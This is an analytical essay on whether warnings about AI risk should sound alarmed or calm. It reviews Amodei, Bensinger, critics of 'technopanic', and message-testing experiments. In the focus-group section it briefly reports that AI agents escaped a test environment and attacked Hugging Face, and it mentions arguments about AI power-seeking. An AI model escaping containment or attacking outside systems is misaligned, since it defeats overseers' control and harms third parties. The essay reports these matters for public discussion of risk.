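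Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends false alarms on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth tolerating to stop one attack. She adds that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now accuse others of crying wolf just for being openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. Several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers had done this over an earlier GPT model, and she did not know of anyone who had. The nearest case is probably GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for most of 2019, but the company's stated fear was misuse, not extinction.

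Grace's arithmetic works only if the villagers keep coming. Suppose the boy shouts whenever he thinks there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and after each false alarm a tenth of the villagers who still respond stop coming. On average he will raise nineteen false alarms before a real wolf appears, and by then only about 14% of the village will come. If only one in a hundred stops coming each time, 83% will. The argument about false alarms depends on how fast trust falls, which experiments can measure. It also depends on whether the boy can give a milder warning. If he can say "probably nothing, but worth a look", he can report a 5% risk without making villagers less likely to come when he shouts about a 90% one.

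### Amodei on backlash

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei blames alarmed campaigners for part of AI safety's later political trouble. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei writes that worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that social media made some of the least sensible people prominent. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable. In his account, the issue became culturally polarised, which led to gridlock, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, even though the real danger was closer. He wants discussion of the risks to be "sober, fact-based,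 and well equipped to survive changing tides".

He reasons similarly about policy. Government rules can destroy economic value, and they coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right. He therefore favours limited rules for now, while researchers look for evidence that would support stronger ones. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be warranted, but he expects a backlash against anyone who says that no action is too extreme.

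Amodei thinks people can be sober and still sound worried. He hopes to "jolt people awake", and he suggests that a competent security official would describe the kind of AI he expects as perhaps the most serious threat a country had ever faced. His last sentence is "We have no time to lose", so it would be hard to accuse him of a missing mood here. He objects to demands that go beyond the evidence, and equally to prophecies of doom and of salvation.

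The timing fits his account. Alarm peaked in 2023, and in February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. But a new American administration had just taken office and investment in AI had grown enormously, and either could have produced the same change without the campaigners' alarm.

Amodei also offers a different explanation, which is money. He argues that American policymakers largely rejected even Anthropic's requests for export controls on chips and what he calls judicious regulation because AI may be worth trillions of dollars a year and few politicians want to restrain it. If mild proposals in sober language fail because of money, a sober tone achieves less than he hopes. He also notes that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI, so alarm has not obviously alienated them. In September 2026, one researcher's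 warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had succeeded where so many others had failed.

Amodei could answer that alarmed campaigners had already made legislators less receptive to milder proposals. Testing this would require finding out why particular legislators turned against regulation. If most of them complained about doomsday talk, that would be good evidence for Amodei's claim. Cruz and Vance did not complain about it in the remarks Soares cited, which is slight evidence against the claim.

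### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, argued in a LessWrong exchange that Anthropic's public statements are much too reassuring. He was speaking for himself. He accepts that anyone who searches can find frightening remarks by Amodei, but he judges Anthropic by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it. By that measure, he thinks, Anthropic comes across as a normal company that has a well-behaved new product and takes its responsibilities seriously.

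One of Bensinger's examples is Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which Amodei gave on stage when an interviewer asked for it. Bensinger doubts that anyone outside the field knows what the phrase means, and he points out that Anthropic's website has no urgent warning on its front page.

Anthropic is very candid compared with most companies, which say nothing about the dangers of their products unless the law requires it. Bensinger instead judges it by what he thinks people owe the public if they are building something that might kill everyone, starting with the loudest possible alarm. His standard is more reasonable here, because Amodei himself says the technology could end in humanity's destruction.

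Bensinger's best evidence is a quote in which Amodei tells lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard to approach, and that it may be best to deal with more imminent risks as practice. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. If he expected anything similar when he spoke to the lawmakers, he misinformed them about a matter of fact by calling the risks "distant".

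Bensinger also accuses Amodei of misdescribing his critics. Amodei uses "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Bensinger takes the targets to be Yudkowsky and Soares, and complains that because Amodei doesn't name them, readers can't check what they said. A person can reach a very high estimate of the risk by ordinary argument, but the label can lead readers to dismiss that estimate as quasi-religious too. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that Amodei tries to look like a sensible moderate by attacking anyone who "speaks too plainly".

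The complaint is only partly fair, because Amodei labels the pessimists but also addresses their argument later in the essay. They argue that an AI system trained on many different goals will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that this is a vague conceptual argument, not a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong. He then gives a more moderate version that does worry him, in which training produces strange and occasionally destructive behaviour for reasons nobody predicted.

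Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. He also calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", mainly because authoritarian countries would carry on, though by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to pace itself. Bensinger makes a good point that pessimism about a halt can be self-fulfilling too. If American leaders believe that China would never agree to a halt, they won't propose one, and then there will be no agreement.

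Bensinger also quotes a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, who wished that Amodei had separated what a reasonable government would do from what is possible when there is little political will. Amodei recommends limited rules partly because the evidence is incomplete and partly because stronger rules would provoke a backlash, so readers cannot tell how much he would ask for if backlash were not a concern.

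Bensinger had misread people too. The exchange began with a post of his that he later called sloppy, and he apologised for making his criticism of the effective altruism movement sound harsher than he meant it. He had also thought, from a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, that MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Buck Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thanked him. A busy official could probably also mistake a measured tone for a lack of worry, since Bensinger did so despite having worked at MIRI for thirteen years.

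No one in the exchange had collected data on Anthropic's public statements. A researcher could settle much of the dispute about the company by sampling a year of those statements, recording how each describes the worst outcomes, and weighting each by the size of its audience.

### Fear and bad policy

In a 2013 law review article, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote about "technopanics", bouts of intense public and political alarm over a new technology that are out of proportion to the harm it does. He argued that they distract people from more serious risks and lead to calls for control. If governments forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe, society also loses inventions it never finds out about. Thierer has since applied this reasoning to AI.

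Past scares are a good reason to be sceptical of a new one, but a poor way to estimate this particular risk. Panics over comic books and video games concerned young people's morals, and the makers of the comics and games did not start those panics. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from its developers. Thierer's point about lost inventions is harder to answer, because it applies even if the danger is real. Someone who wants a pause has to argue that the risk it removes outweighs the medicines and other benefits it delays.

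In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) was more worried about neglect. He thought leaders have limited time and political capital, so those who spend them on superintelligence have less for privacy, fairness and civil rights. His example was the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. They covered only models more powerful than any that then existed, while several companies were laying off the teams working on the harms of current products.

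He also worried that a belief that superintelligence was near might lead governments to accept policies with serious drawbacks, such as licences for training advanced models, which small companies and open-source developers would struggle to obtain. He thought it might also move decisions about AI into bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

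O'Shaughnessy thought Sam Altman escaped difficult questions about copyright and privacy in his Senate testimony by talking about hypothetical future systems. The usual complaint is the reverse, that Altman avoided the subject of extinction. Both criticisms can be right, since Altman could talk about future systems without saying what he feared from them.

Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up poorly. He thought rising costs might soon slow progress and that companies might run out of good training data. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that some of the best engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to AI. The argument about political attention does not depend on those doubts, since it would apply to any danger that drew attention away from others.

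Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic, exaggerating a future danger so that present harms look small and then claiming that only they can control what they have made. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but in 2023 von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Within seconds, she praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States, and she later pushed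 to weaken the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril's evidence about motives is thin. He says none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it, but they had asked for everyone to stop together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. He compares the strategy to Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules that he says Musk used to block a high-speed railway in California, but the state began building the railway anyway. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. Even if they did, a company can profit from a warning that is true. Yudkowsky was already giving this warning in 2017, before these companies had much to protect.

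Thierer and Kayser-Bril both think that fear leads to bad policy, but Thierer expects too much regulation and Kayser-Bril expects too little. Kayser-Bril also says that the companies flood the public with talk of catastrophe, whereas Bensinger says that Anthropic, at least, mostly leaves it out. The same count of public statements would test both claims.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025, gives rough figures on whether concern about extinction has crowded out other concerns about AI. It estimates that research on problems such as bias and fairness outnumbered research on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while the paper estimates that about 125 people across all companies were working on extinction-level risks. According to the paper,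 no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment was known to have passed anywhere, although American states had passed dozens of other AI bills.

These forecasters are on one side of the dispute, and they got the figure of 125 by projecting from a 2022 estimate. Even if the true number were three times higher, it would be hard to say that fear of extinction had taken over the field. O'Shaughnessy could reply that counts of papers and staff do not measure the attention of presidents and prime ministers. Measuring that attention would require a record of what leaders stopped doing about privacy or discrimination when they took up superintelligence, and neither he nor Kayser-Bril provides one. The best evidence of the companies' motives would be internal documents, like those that eventually exposed the tobacco industry, and records of whether companies that warn of extinction lobby against binding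 rules on the products they already sell.

### Whether calm is simply accurate

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in 2025. They think AI may transform society as electricity did, but over decades and with people and institutions in control throughout. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

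"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that better AI methods affect the world only after they are turned into products and people change how they work. Electric dynamos were common for nearly forty years before they showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes are costly, caution slows adoption further. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

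Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI poses an extreme danger, so the missing mood critique does not apply to them. People who do believe the danger is extreme cannot use the same defense. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% cannot justify her calm by pointing out that other people put it near zero.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm has a gap. They say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to others. Someone could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it will not be. Their case justifies calm about extinction only if the other outcomes are very unlikely, or at least impossible to act on.

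Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero but might find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war, by contrast, is a real risk that more observation will not remove. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of AI risk are based on neither past cases nor a precise model, and so should not guide policy. They also expect drastic measures against superintelligence to make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

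The AI Futures Project replied that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also compared the argument to one from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who trusted that the world seldom changes so quickly. The second group thought that predicting a global disaster required too many unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project conceded that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asked only that people who are very unsure about a danger not act as if they were sure there was none.

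The forecasters have the stronger argument. Suppose the risk is either zero or 20%, and each is equally likely. Anyone who has to decide today faces a 10% risk, even if later research could show which figure is right. The prospect of that research matters only if it will settle the question in time. Astronomers had seven years to track the asteroid, and it could do no harm before it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have decades to study AI, so they believe waiting would do little harm. The forecasters expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would leave far less time.

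Most of the disagreement is therefore about speed. The forecasters say that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without hospital approval. That is compatible with the low figure for working hours, because many people can use a tool briefly. Their more important claim is that AI companies, which have no hospital regulator, adopt their own systems at once. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, it could become very capable before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous version. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this feedback loop had already begun at Anthropic, though he has a commercial interest in people believing it.

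Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so faster research changes little by itself. Researchers could help decide between the two sides by checking whether automated research makes AI systems improve faster from one generation to the next, and whether a system can do serious damage from inside the company that built it. Figures on adoption in hospitals and law firms won't settle the disagreement, since both sides could be right about those. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did so at either task, that would weaken their claim that human ability is close to the limit in such fields.

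The two sides are closer on policy than their descriptions of the future suggest. The forecasters call Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" because both sides want transparency from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of accidents.

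## What experiments show about alarmed and calm messages

Soares thinks listeners copy a speaker's confidence, and Amodei thinks alarm causes a backlash. Researchers can test both claims by randomly assigning people to different messages and comparing the groups afterwards.

A message can hold people's attention without changing their beliefs, or change their beliefs without making them trust the speaker, support a law or take action. Most experiments on AI messages measured belief. Most also compared messages about different subjects, such as extinction and job losses, so they are better evidence about what to discuss than about what tone to use.

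### Extinction stories and present harms

O'Shaughnessy and other critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to do so, or how large the impact would be.

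| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of AI | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

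Only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 remain statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses. The extinction headlines raised belief in the danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without consistently lowering concern about present harms. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, was just short of significant. The third study found a small rise instead, with a margin of error of about 0.3, which rules out a fall that large among its participants. Whatever they had read, participants in that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

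This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of worry crowds out the other in readers' minds. It does not address O'Shaughnessy's concern about leaders' time and political capital. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), raises the same concern about funding and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the subject would differ between groups. That suited their question, but it means they did not compare calm wording with alarmed wording. They also asked some participants about petitions and AI policy, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings.

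### The case for concrete harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They accept that the extinction risk is real and want laws that would reduce it. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one works for a think tank. They have a professional interest in showing that some public campaign would work, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction ranks last.

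In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The jobs theme ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

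These data support a ranking of themes, but they don't show that extinction messages fail. Some theme has to rank last, and without a control group that saw no message, we can't tell whether extinction messages made people more or less willing to act. Participants didn't actually sign or write anything. A ranking also favours messages that match what people already believe. A message about jobs may be compelling because most readers already agree with it, in which case it will change few minds.

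Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

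Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They draw on research into other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. They also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the extinction statement of 2023 but rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Their hope that laws prompted by such tragedies will also protect against catastrophe is a prediction, and they warn that campaigns could get no further than measures like age limits.

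A test from the following summer suggests why messages about extinction may have done badly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans responded to scripts about AI risk. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Details then emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The August script described that incident instead of citing the executives. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

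Engagious, an American research firm, gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The August result is therefore only weak evidence that an event persuades sceptics better than an eminent person's alarm. If it does, a ranking of messages from October 2025 may already be out of date. The July groups also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to frighten anyone.

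### Wording, dates and reassurance

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing the style of a text about AI while keeping its facts. It tested anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Four groups read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

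The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. This is slight evidence against the idea that small changes in vocabulary transform public opinion. But both versions were neutral explanations, and calling a machine "smart" need not convey worry.

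A fifth group of 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI, labelled "Doomsday" in the study. One excerpt compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data were about 147,000 times and 37 times more probable, respectively, if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising for articles about catastrophe. The articles contained both frightening facts and urgent language, so we can't tell which changed people's minds.

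The same problem affects the evidence from live talks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin compare the answers of 89 people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among ten self-described experts, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

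Soares measured the effect of his own talk, without a control group, on an audience that had chosen to hear it. Only half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Still, the newcomers did not recoil from a blunt claim about death in the way Trippenbach and colleagues would predict. None of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimate.

A nearer date for transformative AI seems to alarm people only slightly, which weakens the case for dramatic dates. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of its arrival that ranged from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining workers or a universal basic income.

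Reassurance may affect policy more than alarm does. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans, in which some were told about AI's benefits for the environment and others about its harms. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. An official who opens a speech with AI's opportunities may therefore weaken public support for regulation. However, the experiment concerned energy and the environment, and it tested a hopeful message rather than an unemotional one.

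### Tests on legislators

Legislators are also an audience in this dispute. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a field experiment on more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Working with a think tank, they emailed each office a story about AI, expert information, or just a description of the think tank. They measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, but the difference between the two was too small to matter.

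This is much better evidence about politicians than anecdotes from dinners and briefings, because it records real clicks by legislators who did not know they were choosing between styles. But it measures attention, and a legislator who opens a fact sheet may still vote against the bill. The emails also went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and neither story in them involved extinction. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, by the same researchers (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), explains that one story concerned competition with China and the other the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

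Their results favour neither side on tone. A dry fact sheet did about as well as a story, so advocates need not fear that legislators will ignore neutral language or think storytellers unserious. Offices in states with less experience of AI engaged more with both formats.

### Fear and efficacy

Public health researchers have long studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by presenting a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the typical person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

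Messages had about twice the effect when they included a statement about efficacy, which is the audience's belief that an effective response exists and that they can carry it out. The effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. But moving from moderate to high fear added little, and the messages worked better for things people need to do only once, such as having a medical test, than for things they must keep doing.

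The meta-analysis is evidence against a general rule that frightening people turns them away. It also suggests that AI campaigners should spend some of their time on what their listeners can do. This is harder for AI than for smoking, because a smoker can quit, while an ordinary voter can at best help to elect or persuade someone who might make a laboratory safe. The "Doomsday" articles may even have reduced efficacy, since their readers lost confidence in safety testing. Most of the studies varied how frightening the threat looked, but critics of missing moods are concerned with how frightened the speaker looks, and a speaker can describe a frightening threat calmly.

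In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text meant to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12%. The researchers also measured effort by giving participants a tedious task of picking out numbers and planting trees in return for completed pages. None of the eleven increased this effort, and the negative text reduced it.

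Effects on belief and policy support were small. Asking people to write a letter to someone who would live in the future increased policy support the most, by about 2.6%. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which participants instead received AI-written letters from a future person or their own future child. Participants responded emotionally to the letters, but their engagement in climate action did not increase.

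These results suggest that campaigners should be careful about treating attention as success. Millions of people may share an alarming video without becoming more willing to attend a meeting or write to a legislator. Sharing may be enough if a campaign only aims to let people know that experts are worried.

### Advocacy and trust

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested a version of a common argument for calm, that a scientist who sounds like a campaigner will lose the public's trust. They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, which had six versions. In the mildest, he reported a finding. In the others, he described the risks, called for action in general, or supported a specific policy. His credibility fell only in the version in which he called for more nuclear power stations.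 It held up in the rest, including one in which he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations.

Perhaps, then, scientists lose little trust by advocacy itself and more by advocating something the audience dislikes or did not expect. If so, an AI researcher would risk very little by asking for safety testing but might risk more by asking for a worldwide halt, however calmly she spoke. We can't tell how much more from this experiment, because it used a single post by a stranger, with no opponents attacking him. It also varied what the scientist recommended, not how upset he seemed.

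It also did not test the cry-wolf effect, which depends on what happens after the warning. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn studied this effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), asking participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads before possible frost. People followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, though modest changes in the false-alarm rate had little effect. They made better decisions when the forecast gave a probability of frost. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) examined records of American tornadoes and found that deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

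Both results support the advice to state a probability with a warning. But people who live with frost or tornadoes can check dozens of forecasts against the weather, and extinction warnings have no similar record to check.

### Whether expert bodies understate danger

The culture of science may make experts' reports too mild, in which case readers should take a calm report as a low estimate. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues made this argument about climate science in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013).

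They compared earlier projections with what later happened, partly using other scientists' published comparisons. Global temperature had risen roughly as the IPCC, the international climate panel, projected. Sea level had risen faster than projected. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was under 2. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models predicted. They then looked at how scientists had written particular assessments. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but these figures left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because scientists did not understand them well enough to give a number. Many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case.

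Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists' projections erred towards the less dramatic side. If the errors were random, about as many projections should have been too high as too low. Brysse and colleagues blamed the norms of science. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Scientists also feared that opponents would call them alarmists.

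The evidence is suggestive. The researchers examined a handful of important quantities, not a random sample of projections, and some of the quantities are related, since warming affects both ice and sea level. They could measure the errors but had to infer the motives. Some errors also went in the other direction. The same 2007 report, for example, wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

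The argument is even harder to apply to AI, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way climate scientists could check their projections against tide gauges and satellites. The closest equivalent is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. Those forecasters erred on the undramatic side, but they were predicting ability, and a more able system is not necessarily more dangerous.

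The pressures on AI researchers are also mixed. Those who write consensus reports probably share the climate scientists' caution, and employees of AI companies have a commercial reason to play down danger. But hundreds of researchers signed a statement about extinction, and some companies may gain from making their products sound powerful. A researcher could test for "least drama" in AI by asking each contributor to an international report for a private estimate of the main risks before drafting began, then asking readers what level of risk the finished report implied. If the readers' estimates were consistently lower than the contributors', the report would have understated what its experts believed.

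### An experiment on tone

None of these experiments had the same speaker make the same claim about AI in both a calm voice and an alarmed one. That comparison is needed to address the dispute, and it would not be difficult to make. An AI researcher who believes the risk of extinction is 10% could record one short script three times, first in the flat voice of a budget briefing, then gravely but steadily, and finally with visible distress. Several researchers, both men and women, should record it so that the result does not depend on one person's acting.

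Participants would each watch one recording and then answer questions on several outcomes:

- whether the speaker believes what she said, which tests the missing mood inference as ordinary listeners make it;
- what probability they themselves put on catastrophe, which tests whether tone conveys danger beyond the stated figure;
- how far they trust her, and whether they support a testing law or a pause.

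To measure action, the researchers could offer participants a real petition, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did on Change.org in a study of automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers should also ask about trust again some weeks later, since the impression made by a trembling voice may fade.

About 1,600 people per recording would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two recordings. The three recordings would need 4,800 people in total, the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third study. Half of the participants could hear an extra sentence about what viewers can do. Detecting whether that sentence changes the effect of tone by a tenth of a standard deviation would take about four times as many people.

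Testing these messages on politicians would require a separate experiment, and campaigners already have access to them. Control AI began briefing parliamentarians on extinction risk in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. A group like this could randomly assign politicians to a grave briefing or a dry one with the same content. But with 70 politicians in each group, the experiment would probably detect only a difference of at least about 24 percentage points in the share who signed. Emailing the recordings to state legislators, as Schiff and Schiff did with their stories, would reach more than 7,300 offices and could detect much smaller differences, though mainly in who clicked and watched.

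## Politicians between optimism and alarm, January 2025 to June 2026

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and admitted at most 100 people, from 30 countries. France hosted a successor in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. France welcomed more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

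Over the following months, the American government spoke of AI mainly as an opportunity and a contest with China, and Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute. Meanwhile, more members of Congress than before said publicly that people might lose control of AI.

### The Paris summit

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. A British government spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. Several AI policy analysts complained that the statement avoided catastrophic risk altogether, and Yoshua Bengio said the summit had missed an opportunity to face the risks realistically.

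J.D. Vance, who had become vice president three weeks earlier, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

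The Council of the European Union (2025) sent the statement's text to its members' delegations on 7 February, four days before his speech, so the speech did not make the statement mild. American negotiators may have influenced the text earlier, since Mowshowitz believed they had demanded that it leave out the main safety issues.

Vance's cheerfulness fits his view of AI, so the "missing mood" critique does not apply to him. He never said that AI might cause a catastrophe, and referred only to things "that could be conceived as dangerous, like AI". His remark about hand-wringing is itself a complaint about mood, because it criticises people for fretting without identifying an error in their views, and anxious people may still be right about a risk.

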